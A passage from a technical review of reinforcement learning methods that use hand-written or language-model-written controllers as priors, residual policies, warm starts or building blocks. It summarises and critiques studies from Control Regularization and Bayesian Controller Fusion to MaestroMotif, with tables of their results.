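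They tested this with a prior whose average action earned 60% of the best possible return. They lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients became enormous, and returns stalled or collapsed. An even smaller variance produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. The same average action could therefore help or prevent learning, depending on the prior's variance.

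Priors trained on demonstrations can become overconfident. Rudner and colleagues found that a neural network's variance was appropriately small near the demonstrations, but even smaller in states far from them, where the network had no training data. Setting a minimum variance prevents numerical failure but doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty for departing from the prior still pulls the agent towards bad actions in unfamiliar states.

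Their solution was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the data. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to open a door. All the priors had the same average actions, which by themselves opened the door about 80% of the time. The trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance, but never more than 20% of the time with variances from neural networks, including variances kept above about 0.01.

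A written controller is deterministic, so its author has to choose a variance to use it as a prior. These results suggest choosing the variance separately for different states, with a narrow prior where the author has tested the controller and a wide one elsewhere. A single cautious variance for the whole task would have the same problem as the variance floor.

### Averaging the two actions

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent close to the written policy by averaging their actions:

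$$u(s) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_\theta(s) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{prior}}(s)$$

This average minimises the squared distance to the learner's action plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance to the written one. It is also a residual policy, because it equals the written action plus $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the difference between the learner's action and the written one. With $\lambda = 4$, that fraction is one fifth. At the fork, the written policy steers at −0.6. Even if the learner steers as far right as it can, the average is −0.28, so the robot still goes left.

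Averaging makes learning steadier. Cheng and colleagues prove that it multiplies the variance from noisy policy gradients by $1/(1+\lambda)^2$, or 4% at $\lambda = 4$. It also introduces bias, so after training, the policy's distance from the best one can be as much as $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the written policy's own distance, or 80% at $\lambda = 4$. If the written controller has certain stability properties, the system also stays within a known region throughout training, and the region shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

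They tested the method on a balancing pole, on road data from a line of five cars and in a racing simulator. The pole controller came from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%. The car controller kept a large distance from its neighbours and wasted fuel. In all three tasks, suitably weighted averages did better than both the written controller and an agent that learned from scratch. The best fixed $\lambda$ was about 4 for the pole and 5 for the cars. On the pole, averaging also worked better than adding the equivalent penalty to the training objective, even though the two have the same solution in theory.

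The weight can also vary from state to state. Cheng and colleagues set

$$\lambda(s_t) = \lambda_{\max}\big(1 - e^{-C|\delta_{t-1}|}\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the estimated value of the last step and what followed. A large error means that the learner doesn't yet understand this part of the task, so the written policy gets more weight. This rule gave the best result in the racing simulator and did well on the other two tasks.

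It could fail badly with sparse reward, though, because a small error shows only that the agent can predict its own results, which may be consistently bad. On a task like the lock with continuous actions, an agent that has never succeeded gets zero reward on every attempt and correctly predicts this. Its error is then zero, so the written policy loses all its weight before the agent has learned anything.

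### Weighing the policies by their uncertainty

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, use the learner's uncertainty about its action instead. Both the written policy and the learner supply a bell curve of possible actions, and the agent samples from the product of the two. If the learner has mean $\mu_\pi$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, and the written policy has $\mu_\psi$ and $\sigma_\psi$, the product has the mean

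$$\mu = w\,\mu_\pi + (1-w)\,\mu_\psi, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_\pi/\sigma_\psi)^2}$$

When the written policy and the learner are combined, the more certain one gets more weight. Suppose the written policy gives a mean speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learner gives a mean of 0.8. If the learner's standard deviation is 1, the combined mean is 0.32. If the learner's standard deviation falls to 0.1, the combined mean rises to 0.78. To measure the learner's uncertainty, Rana and colleagues train ten copies of it and combine their predictions. Where the copies disagree, usually in unfamiliar states, the combined policy mostly follows the written one.

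The experiments covered two tasks. In one, a wheeled robot crossed an arena with obstacles, and the written policy steered towards the goal and away from anything nearby. In the other, an arm reached for a target while keeping its joints free to move in any direction, and the written policy moved the hand in a straight line regardless of the joints. The table shows how far each trained agent improved on the written policy's return, with ten random seeds per method.

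| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion by uncertainty | 116% | 282% |
| Fusion with a fixed schedule | 109% | 229% |
| Residual learning | 95% | 110% |
| Control regularisation, adaptive weight | 42% | Did not learn |
| KL penalty, self-adjusting weight | 21% | Did not learn |

SAC trained from scratch failed on both tasks. The fusion figures are for the learned policy acting at the end without help from the written policy.

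Rana and colleagues describe two existing ways to adapt the penalty to the quality of the prior. One learns the penalty's weight automatically, and the other gradually permits more divergence but needs a carefully chosen schedule. They tested the first, and it still kept the robot close to the written policy's path. In navigation, fixed-schedule fusion came close to the uncertainty-based version, which suggests that much of the gain there came from combining the policies during exploration and less from the measure of uncertainty.

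Fusion also depends on a minimum standard deviation for the written policy, chosen by hand. Rana and colleagues added this minimum because the value they calculated from sensor noise was usually too small to matter. In navigation, where actions ranged from −1 to 1, minimums from 0.5 to 1 worked best. With much lower values, the written policy dominated and the agent failed to learn. Above 1, the policy's guidance was too weak and the agent also failed.

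The quality of the written policy mattered less than this setting, as long as the policy contained some useful knowledge. A controller that drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles still helped the agent learn a much better policy, although it also caused collisions. A controller that chose actions at random did not help.

### Rules that training can adjust

All these methods keep the written policy fixed, but *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) lets training change it. It starts from fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. For example, a person may know that a car far to the right of the road's centre should steer left, without knowing what distance counts as far. If $x$ is the distance from the centre, the condition might have the strength $0.5x - 1$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is then false at a distance of 2, half true at 3 and fully true at 4.

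A rule with $k$ conditions supports its action with strength

$$w = \beta_{k+1}\min\big[\beta_1\mu_1(s), \dots, \beta_k\mu_k(s)\big]$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the strength of condition $i$. All the weights $\beta$ start at 1, so the rules initially behave as written. Training can then change the importance of a whole rule or of one condition. If several rules support the same action, the strongest one counts.

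A second network takes these preferences $p$ and produces refined ones, $p'$, including for states that no rule covers. The state determines this network's weights, so it can correct the same advice differently in different situations. With discrete actions, the agent chooses according to

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{w_1 p_a + w_2 p'_a}{\tau}\Big), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

This has the same structure as the optimum under a policy prior, with one factor from the rules and one from the learner. The weight $w_1$ starts high and falls steadily during training.

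Zhang and colleagues tested the system with PPO on CartPole, two versions of Lunar Lander and the game Flappy Bird. In five trials per task, the combination learned faster than PPO alone, even when the rules performed very poorly by themselves. The rules still helped when CartPole's rewards were made sparser.

A fuzzy rule can almost determine the agent's choice even when it is only partly true. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau = 0.1$, so with $w_1$ near 1 and two actions, a half-true rule gives its action a probability of 99%. Suppose a rule's condition is fully true but the rule recommends the wrong action, and $w_1 = 0.7$. Because the refined preferences lie between 0 and 1, the agent follows the rule 98% of the time even if the second network favors the other action as strongly as possible. The network can override the rule only once $w_1$ drops below 0.5. Until then, the agent can correct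 the mistake only by reducing the rule's own weights, which it has to learn to do from the 2% of choices that go the other way.

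## Starting a network from the written policy

All the methods described so far run the written policy during training. A warm start transfers the policy's knowledge into the learner's network before training, so that learning begins from something better than random weights. An author can transfer the policy's actions, the values of the states it visits, or the rules themselves.

To transfer actions, the author runs the program, records what it does in each state and trains the network to predict the recorded action. This is called behaviour cloning, and it minimises

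$$-\sum_{(s,a)}\log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

over the recorded pairs. The copy inherits the program's mistakes. It also hides the program's gaps, because the network still produces an action in states where the program would return "unknown".

To transfer values, the author records returns and trains the network to predict the return that follows each state. The trained network ranks states but does not indicate which action to take. For example, the coarse program for the lock makes each right choice with probability 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the value of a position under this program rises from 0.11 at the first choice to 0.8 at the last.

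Transferring the rules themselves requires no recorded data, but the network needs a structure that matches the program.

### Rules as weights

Maclin and Shavlik turned single pieces of advice into hidden units. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a complete policy. Their network, called a ProLoNet, is a decision tree with adjustable parts. Each condition becomes a unit

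$$D_n = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w_n^\top x - c_n)\big)$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $w_n$ selects the input to test, $c_n$ is the threshold and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The number $\alpha$ sets how sharply the condition switches from false to true.

Suppose an expert writes this rule for CartPole, "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". Position is the first of four inputs, so $w = (1,0,0,0)$ and $c = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$ and the cart at position 2, the condition has a truth value of 0.88, so the network gives "left" a score of 0.88 and "right" a score of 0.12. In a deeper tree, the network multiplies the truth values along each path.

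A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Silva and Gombolay's worked example leaves out this step and gives "left" a probability of 0.88, but with the softmax it is 0.68. Even when a condition is completely true, its action gets a probability of only 0.73. The agent therefore starts by following the program only loosely, which leaves room for exploration.

Training with PPO can shift a threshold, add another input to a condition or change the recommended action. A small tree can represent only simple policies, so the system also trains a deeper copy with an extra, random condition at every leaf. It adopts an extra condition where doing so makes the choice of action more decisive.

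To test flawed rules, Silva and Gombolay reversed the sign of randomly chosen weights, thresholds and action scores. The table shows average cumulative reward in thousands. In the third task, the agent controls three soldiers who hunt enemies in the game StarCraft II.

| Task | Original rules | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 15% reversed | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 449 ± 15 | 426 ± 30 | 369 ± 28 | 424 ± 29 | 401 ± 26 |
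| Lunar Lander | 86 ± 33 | 50 ± 22 | 45 ± 22 | 45 ± 22 | 55 ± 19 |
| StarCraft hunt | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.1 | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |

They conclude that the network tolerates flawed rules in the first two tasks. That seems generous for Lunar Lander, where reversing 5% of the parameters removed the whole advantage over a random start. In the StarCraft task, the flawed rules cut the reward by a third to a half but were still much better than no rules. The percentages of reversed parameters may also overstate how much the rules were damaged, because most of the weights start at zero, and if the reversals were applied to single numbers, many had no effect.

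The largest benefit came in full games of StarCraft II, which Silva and Gombolay simplified to 44 commands. The rules alone won 11% to 14% of games at each of four difficulty levels. After training, the agent won every game against the two easiest opponents, 82% against the next and 26% against the hardest. No other agent, including one that spent its first 1,000 episodes imitating the same rules, won a game in 5,000 episodes. Silva and Gombolay undid any update that lowered the agent's chance of winning, which would help preserve a good initial policy.

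They also asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to write rules for two drones that track wildfires. Each session took about 45 minutes. Before training, the median reward was −23 with the written rules and −87 with a random start. After training, these rose to −7.9 and −52. The participants built their rules from a menu of ready-made conditions, such as whether a fire lies to the west, so part of the knowledge came from the menu, which had already narrowed the problem to the facts that matter.

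These participants supplied actions but no values. Silva and Gombolay started the critic as a copy of the actor, so it began with the right conditions but meaningless value estimates.

### A good actor with an untrained critic

PPO can cope with a poor critic because it also learns from the rewards the agent receives. Actor-critic methods that rely only on the critic's estimates are more vulnerable to a poor critic. Uchendu and colleagues showed this by training an agent to medium performance, then keeping its actor, replacing its critic with a random one and continuing training. The agent's performance fell as the actor followed the new critic's arbitrary estimates.

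Sparse reward makes the loss hard to reverse. A copied policy that makes each of the lock's ten choices correctly with probability 0.99 succeeds in 90% of episodes. The success rate falls to 35% at 0.9 and to below 1% at 0.6, where the agent almost never receives the reward that could restore its behaviour. *Policy Decorator* (2024) gives the same explanation for failures in fine-tuning, the further training of a network that already has some skill.

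The obvious remedy is to hold the actor fixed while the critic learns, as Silver and colleagues did with their residual policies. Uchendu and colleagues repeated their own experiment with 100,000 steps of critic-only training and describe the result as a stronger baseline. A written policy suits this remedy because its author can run it to produce as much data as the critic needs.

A critic that has already been trained can still harm the policy. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied critics trained on recorded data to give low values to unfamiliar actions. Suppose such a critic correctly values the current action at 0.9 but values the next, unfamiliar one at only 0.2. The update pulls the 0.9 down towards 0.2, and the lower estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous step. Zhou and colleagues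 call this a "downward spiral". By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost its skill.

They prevented the spiral by running the fixed policy for 5,000 steps and then training on fresh experience. A real robot at first inserted a peg in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes, including 11 spent collecting those first steps, it succeeded in all 20. An agent that learned from scratch with the same recorded data failed in all 20 trials after 50 minutes.

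In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues go further and discard the old critic. They clone an actor from recorded data, add a new critic and train both on the same data for 10,000 steps, which takes about 30 seconds. On a puzzle for a simulated robot arm, the method raised one algorithm's final success rate from under 0.4 to about 0.7, but it gave no consistent gain on three other manipulation tasks. Without the 10,000 steps, training could become unstable.

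Whether to keep the old critic seems to depend on the data it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues found that starting from the trained critic sped up learning in mazes, where the recordings covered many states, but made no difference in some other tasks. Uchendu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they copied all the starting policy's networks into the learner and then used roll-in. In the large maze with fixed goals, the copied networks scored 0.5 with 100,000 recorded steps, while new networks scored 36.3. With a million recorded steps, the copied networks scored 72.2 and the new ones 62.9.

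### Skills that fade before the agent uses them

A copied policy can decay during fine-tuning even if its critic is trained first. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They used a network cloned from 115 billion steps of AutoAscend, a handwritten, rule-based program that plays the long and difficult dungeon game NetHack. The cloned network scored about 5,000 points. They trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network fixed, but the agent still lost its skill in fine-tuning and did not recover.

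They attribute this to the order in which the agent meets the states. Small errors in the copied policy add up, so the agent rarely leaves the first level of the dungeon, and early training improves play only there. But the network uses the same weights for every level, so these updates also change its behavior on deeper levels, where no new experience corrects the damage. By the time the agent reaches those levels, it has lost the skill it copied.

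Adding a penalty for departing from the original policy raised the score above 10,000. The penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original copy. This works like a policy prior, with the two policies swapped inside the divergence. It applies only in states that the agent visits, so it did little to preserve a puzzle-solving skill that the agent needed deeper in the dungeon. Applying the penalty to stored states from AutoAscend's own games preserved that skill better, although the overall score was lower.

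A program that is right only for the end of a task has the same problem. Wołczyk and colleagues gave a simulated robot a network that could perform the last two of four sub-tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than learning from scratch, because the robot lost those skills while it learned the first two. When it trained with stored examples of the original behaviour, it completed all four sub-tasks in 80% of attempts. But the researchers warn that preserving a poor policy can prevent the agent from improving on it.

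### Advice written by a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) compares two kinds of warm start and tests how well each works when the advice is deliberately degraded. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent finds keys, opens doors and fetches objects. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven area around it, and rewards are sparse.

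The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the advice in RLang. Its prompt contained the language's documentation, a description of the task and sometimes a strategy in words. Some programs use only what the agent can see, while others use the full state of the grid. For the latter, the prompt also included ready-made functions such as `go_to(object)`. Kadkol and Wong ran each program and described any failures to the model so that it could try again. The simplest task required no corrections and the longest about six.

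They describe the cost in human effort as effectively zero, but someone still had to supply the functions, watch the runs and diagnose the failures. People can also miss mistakes when they inspect a program. In the condensed program they print for a task with a locked door, one rule makes the agent try to open any locked door straight ahead without checking whether it has the key. An agent that faced the door before it had the key would keep trying forever.

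The learner is a DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a store of past experience. In both methods, it also uses the advice to explore. It follows the advice with probability $\epsilon/2$, acts at random with probability $\epsilon/2$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. $\epsilon$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, so the learner follows the advice for 25% of its actions at the start and 2.5% after that period.

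The first method, a direct warm start, runs the advice, keeps only the successful episodes and trains the Q-function on them before the agent acts. The loss for each recorded action is

$$\big(y_1 - Q(o,a)\big)^2 + \big(y_{10} - Q(o,a)\big)^2$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $y_1$ is the usual one-step target and $y_{10}$ is a ten-step target, which carries the final reward back faster.

When the advice was based on the agent's own view, the direct warm start improved early learning on all four tasks. On the three tasks with objects, an ordinary DQN's performance stayed near zero for most of training.

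### Giving every action the same value

The direct warm start trains only the values of actions that the advice took, so the agent begins by repeating them, right or wrong. Kadkol and Wong's second method, value warm start, transfers no preference among actions. It has five steps:

1. Run the advice for 200 episodes and keep them all, including failures.
2. Train an actor to copy the advice using only what the agent can see.
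3. Run the copied actor for another 200 episodes without changing it.
4. Train a network $V(o)$ to predict the return that followed each observation.
5. Copy this network into the Q-function and set $Q(o,a) = V(o)$ for every action.

The copied actor is necessary because the advice in this experiment uses the full state, but the values should describe what an agent with a limited view can achieve.

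All actions start equal, but the first updates separate them. If an action leads from $o$ to $o'$ with reward $r$, its value rises when

$$r + \gamma V(o') > V(o)$$

and falls when the left side is smaller. The agent can therefore learn from a single step towards a promising state, long before it completes the task.

Knowing the coarse program's exact values would make the lock very easy. The first position is worth 0.107 under that program and the second 0.134, so the value of a right first choice rises, while the value of a wrong one, which ends the episode, falls towards zero. A greedy agent therefore never repeats a mistake and opens the lock within eleven episodes, like an agent that remembers which choices failed. That count excludes the episodes needed to estimate the values.

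On the lock, giving every action the same positive value would work almost as well, because a wrong choice immediately loses value. Kadkol and Wong did not test a constant starting value, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from the pattern of values and how much from optimism.

### Replacing skills with random actions

The main test uses UnlockPickup, in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. Kadkol and Wong started with an optimal program written by the language model and divided it into eight sub-skills: finding the key, picking it up, walking to the door, opening it, walking to a place to drop the key, dropping it, finding the box and picking it up. They chose five of these and replaced them with random actions, first one at a time and then in all ten pairs, and trained with five random seeds.

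The table shows results for value warm start with one sub-skill replaced. Kadkol and Wong do not separately discuss the fifth replacement, in which random moves replace finding the key.

| Sub-skill replaced | Return of the advice alone | Learner's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
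| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Much slower, reaching a similar return only near the end |

The ordinary DQN stayed near zero throughout. With two sub-skills replaced, most agents reached a high return after 1 to 1.5 million steps. Pairs that included opening the door or picking up the key recovered fastest. The slowest pair, walking to the door and finding the box, levelled off at around 0.6 and varied widely between runs.

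The direct warm start did much worse with the same damaged advice. In most cases its returns started high, then fell almost to zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. With one sub-skill replaced, they recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million steps. With one pair of sub-skills replaced, picking up the key and finding the box, they reached only about 0.2. Returns for the value warm start began near zero and rose without collapsing.

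Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to further training erasing the copied behaviour before the agent learns to make up for the missing skill. The missing skill can't fully explain the collapse, because returns also collapsed when the advice alone earned 0.88. The shrinking role of the advice can't fully explain it either, because both methods used the same exploration schedule.

The direct warm start used only successful episodes, which may be part of the problem. Uchendu and colleagues note that value functions need both good and bad data, and *Policy Decorator* reports that a critic trained only on demonstrations without failures did little for later learning. Another possible cause is that the advice was based on the whole grid, so the same view can appear in the data with different actions, depending on objects the agent can't see. Value warm start changes several things at once,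 including the use of failures, full returns and a copied actor, so the experiment doesn't show which one prevented the collapse.

### Which gaps the learner fills quickly

The learner recovered quickly when random actions could still complete the sub-skill. MiniGrid has seven actions, so an agent in front of the key picks it up at random about once in seven tries. If it turns away, the rest of the program leads it back. Random moves rarely find the box, because that takes many suitable moves in a row, through a doorway and across a second room.

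How often the advice reaches the reward could also explain the results, since the order of recovery matches the order of the advice's own returns. But the relationship isn't proportional. Advice with a return of 0.56 led to almost the same learning speed as advice with a return of 0.88, while a return of 0.2 led to a long delay. Returns also don't measure exactly how often the advice succeeds, because MiniGrid's standard reward is lower for slower successes.

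The position of the gap may matter too. An agent can practise walking to the door as soon as it has the key, but it can practise finding the box only in episodes where it has already opened the door. The copied actor has the same difficulty, so few of its 200 episodes would show the value of getting close to the box. Finding the box takes a long search, comes late in the task and is the part whose replacement lowers the advice's return the most, so these five replacements can't separate the three explanations. A better test would compare gaps that reduce the advice's return by the same amount but occur at different points in the task.

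The comparison with the ordinary DQN also exaggerates what the warm start contributes. That agent explored without advice and had no equivalent of the 400 episodes collected beforehand. From its first step, it took the action with the highest estimated value half the time, when those estimates were still arbitrary. Kadkol and Wong did not include an agent with the exploration advice but random initial weights, which would have shown how much the warm start adds. They tested the damaged programs on a single small task with one learning algorithm. Both before training and during exploration, the advice used the full state of the grid, which a real robot would rarely have.

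Random actions are also a mild kind of fault. They resemble a gap in the program more than a wrong rule, because they sometimes succeed. Kadkol and Wong tested more systematic errors in a separate experiment with handwritten programs, which used only the agent's view and the direct warm start:

- The Bad program reacts only to the square ahead and does not check what the agent is carrying, so it may try the door before it has the key.
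- The Good program puts the sub-tasks in the right order but does not steer towards objects.
- The Best program adds steering and turns aside before dropping the key, so that the key doesn't block the box.

On the two easier tasks, agents reached similar returns within a million steps whichever of the three programs they had. On UnlockPickup, agents with the Good and Best programs started with returns of 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The agent with the Bad program earned almost nothing for 500,000 steps and levelled off near 0.1. Steering was therefore much easier to learn than the order of the sub-tasks.

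Kadkol and Wong did not try value warm start with the Bad program, and it might not have helped. On the lock, a program with a single wrong rule never succeeds, so every recorded return and every starting value would be zero. The learner would then have no more information than if it had started from scratch.

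## Programs written by language models

A language model can write a hundred candidate programs in the time a person takes to write one, but someone still has to describe the task, and the programs can be badly wrong. When Kadkol and Wong had a model translate task descriptions into RLang, for example, some of the resulting policies walked in circles, alternated between two actions or left out a sub-skill. Researchers have used only fragments of such programs, treated them as loose limits on a learner, or asked the model for structure and left the behaviour to training. With newer models, they also ask for the whole policy.

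### Useful fragments of programs that fail

Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025), in *InnateCoder*, start from the assumption that a generated program will rarely solve the task but may contain parts that help. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the grammar of a small programming language designed for it. It writes 120 programs for MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, or 100 for each Karel puzzle, in which a robot on a grid picks up and puts down markers.
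2. The system splits each program into its grammatical parts. From "if $b$ then $c_1\,c_2$", it takes the whole statement, the condition $b$, each command and the pair of commands.
3. It discards parts that can't run by themselves, such as conditions, and tests the rest in several hundred game states. If two parts choose the same actions in all of them, it keeps only one. The remaining parts are the options.
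4. A search starts from a random program and makes 1,000 variants by replacing randomly chosen parts. It uses the options for these replacements with probability 0.6 and new random code otherwise.
5. The search moves to the best variant and repeats. When no variant is better, it restarts from another random program.

The options here are building blocks for one larger program, so they don't add to the choices an agent faces at every step. Those extra choices slowed learning in Jong and colleagues' maze. On one MicroRTS map, sets of 5,000 options or more worked better than sets of 1,400 or fewer, and performance did not fall even with 30,000. Moraes and colleagues suggest that the share of useful options stays about the same as the set grows.

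The lock shows why the share of programs with a correct half matters. Suppose a model writes ten programs and none opens the lock, but one has the first five choices right and another has the last five right. A search that joins a random first half to a random second half takes 100 tries on average, compared with 1,024 for random choices. If the model writes forty programs and still gets each half right only once, the average rises to 1,600 tries.

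Moraes and colleagues ran each system 30 times. The language model's best whole program did poorly on every task. The search with options often needed far fewer games than the same search without them. On four of the ten Karel puzzles, both searches reached the maximum return of 1 within 100,000 episodes. On the other six, the options raised the return, for example from 0.59 to 1.00 when a robot had to clean a house and from 0.21 to 0.39 in a version of the game Snake. In MicroRTS, the search did worse with fragments of random programs than with no fragments, so the gain there came from what the model had written, not simply from reusing code.

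They also played nine of the finished MicroRTS programs against the winners of three past competitions. COAC and Mayari are programs written by people, and RAISocketAI is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows win rates over four maps, with draws counted as half a win.

| Source of the fragments | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|
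| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% |

These matches compare the strength of finished programs, and the machine-written ones came from a long search, so the results don't show whether people or models make fewer mistakes when they write programs. None of the studies in this section gave people and models the same assignment and counted their errors.

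Human knowledge still helped when it was included in the prompt. In a separate test on the Karel puzzles, explaining how to earn the reward clearly improved performance on two puzzles and did not lower it on any.

### Limits around a rough controller

*CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses whole programs written by a language model, but only to restrict what a learner tries early in training. The learner has to make three simulated robots move forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. The language model, Gemini 2.0, is given a description of the robot's sensors and motors and the simulator's file on its body, and writes five controllers with fixed numerical settings.

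Zhao and colleagues run each controller for one episode and choose among them by watching the videos. They don't trust the returns, because a Hopper that stands still earns about 1,000, while one that hops forward and soon falls can earn less despite being a better starting point.

During training, the learner's action $a$ must stay close to the written action:

$$\hat\pi(s) - 0.3 \;\le\; a \;\le\; \hat\pi(s) + 0.3$$

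apart from some exploration noise. These limits apply with probability

$$\epsilon_t = \max\Big(1 - \frac{t}{0.2\,T},\; 0\Big)$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. The limits therefore apply all the time at the start, half the time after 10% of training and never after 20%. The permitted range stays equally narrow throughout, but the learner has to respect it less and less often. The network also receives the current limits as an input, so it can learn to act with and without them.

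While the limits apply, the method is equivalent to a residual policy with a maximum correction of 0.3, so it can't fix a controller whose plan is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues used TD3 as the learner. They compared their method with plain TD3 and with a version whose limits came from a fully trained expert network, using ten random seeds.

| Robot | Return of the chosen controller | Highest return among the candidates | Return of the expert network | Learning with the generated controller |
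|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 408 | 1,007 | 3,245 | Between plain TD3 and the expert's limits |
| Walker2d | 225 | 1,021 | 3,965 | About the same as plain TD3 |
| Ant | 382 | 612 | 5,241 | Close to the expert's limits |

A controller's own return poorly predicted how much it helped the learner. The Ant controller earned only 7% of the expert's return and walked quickly in random directions, but it helped almost as much as the expert. The Walker2d controller earned 6% and gave no visible help. It only stood or tilted, so it gave the learner no examples of alternating its legs. Choosing controllers by video therefore makes sense, but Zhao and colleagues did not train with the highest-scoring candidates, so how much the human choice contributed can't be determined from the results.

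They also tested limits around random actions, the equivalent of a useless program. The learner still ended close to plain TD3 because the limits were removed after a fifth of training. When the limits stayed in place and were not included in the network's input, the learner failed to learn.

### Written conditions and learned skills

Walker2d's controller failed at the detailed movement, which is the part that Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, leave to training. Their system gives the language model the structure to write instead. They tested it on NetHack with five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars to find out whether items are cursed. Building the skills takes four phases:

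1. People describe each skill in words. A language model looks at pairs of game situations and picks the one that fits the description better. A network $r$ then learns to predict these choices and becomes the skill's reward function.
2. People describe when each skill should start and stop, and a larger model turns the descriptions into code.
3. People describe how to alternate the skills during training, for example by switching to trading when a shopkeeper is in view. The model writes this policy over options as code too.
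4. Reinforcement learning trains the skills. Whenever one stops, the written code chooses the next.

The reward network in the first phase uses

$$P(s_a \succ s_b) = \frac{e^{r(s_a)}}{e^{r(s_a)} + e^{r(s_b)}}$$

for the probability that the model prefers situation $s_a$ to $s_b$. If the rewards differ by 1, this probability is 73%. The skills are learnable options, but unlike RLang's pseudo-reward, this reward can guide them at any time while they run.

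Once the skills are trained, a user can describe a new task in words, and the language model writes a new policy over options without any further training of the skills. The table shows how often each agent reached three places in the game. "Motif" trains a separate policy for each task, using a reward that also comes from a language model's preferences. The last column shows results for an agent trained on the real task reward and the game score.

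| Destination | MaestroMotif | Language model choosing every action | Motif | Training on task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif succeeded in 7% to 25% of attempts on three tasks with several stages, such as finding the Mines, eating there when hungry and then reaching Delphi. Motif and the model that chose every action never succeeded. The comparison with Motif is the most informative, because both methods learn from a language model's preferences but only MaestroMotif divides the task into skills.

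People still supplied much of the knowledge. They chose the five skills, two of which closely match the benchmark's tests of trading and identifying items. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the agent can't perform a task if no combination of its skills is enough. Their main experiments don't include hand-coded start and stop conditions, so they can't show whether the model's conditions are better or worse than a person's.

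Most skills failed to improve, even on their own rewards, when the agent practised each one in a separate episode. When the written policy instead alternated skills within an episode, the agent learned the simple ones first and used them to reach shops and altars, where it could practise the others.

*HuGo* (2026) divides the work similarly for a humanoid robot. The language model writes code that sets where the robot stands, where it reaches and when it starts the next stage, while a separate low-level policy carries out the commands.

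### Programs for the whole task

The experiments with fragments, limits and skills used models from 2024. By late 2026, models could often write a complete policy that needed no training. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* with Codex, a coding agent that can read files, write programs and run them without human help. Codex used the model GPT-6 Astra.

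The coding agent reads the source code of the environment, which contains the rules for transitions and rewards. It then writes a policy, tests it, studies the failures and revises the policy, using at most 1,600 episodes in total. The final program runs without the language model and receives only the observations a trained agent would receive.

The programs beat the standard model-free learner, which doesn't learn to predict its environment, on 15 of 16 tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, with scores averaged over three runs. Battles and DoorKey are scored by success rate, and the other two tasks by return. The last two columns count the steps before the method first reached a set target, including steps spent on failed programs.

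| Task | Model-free learner | Program without source code | Program with source code | Steps, learner | Steps, program with source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never | 1,789 |
| StarCraft, corridor battle | 0% | 94% | 99% | Never | 47,744 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | 95% | 79% | 85% | 490,910 | 27,413 (two of three runs) |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 228 | 291 | 290 | 2,133,333 | 20,316 |
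| Bipedal Walker | 209 | 236 | 296 | 633,333 | 529,773 |

Some of the model-free learners are weak baselines. DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment, reached the target on DoorKey in 400,000 steps and beat the programs on both walking tasks.

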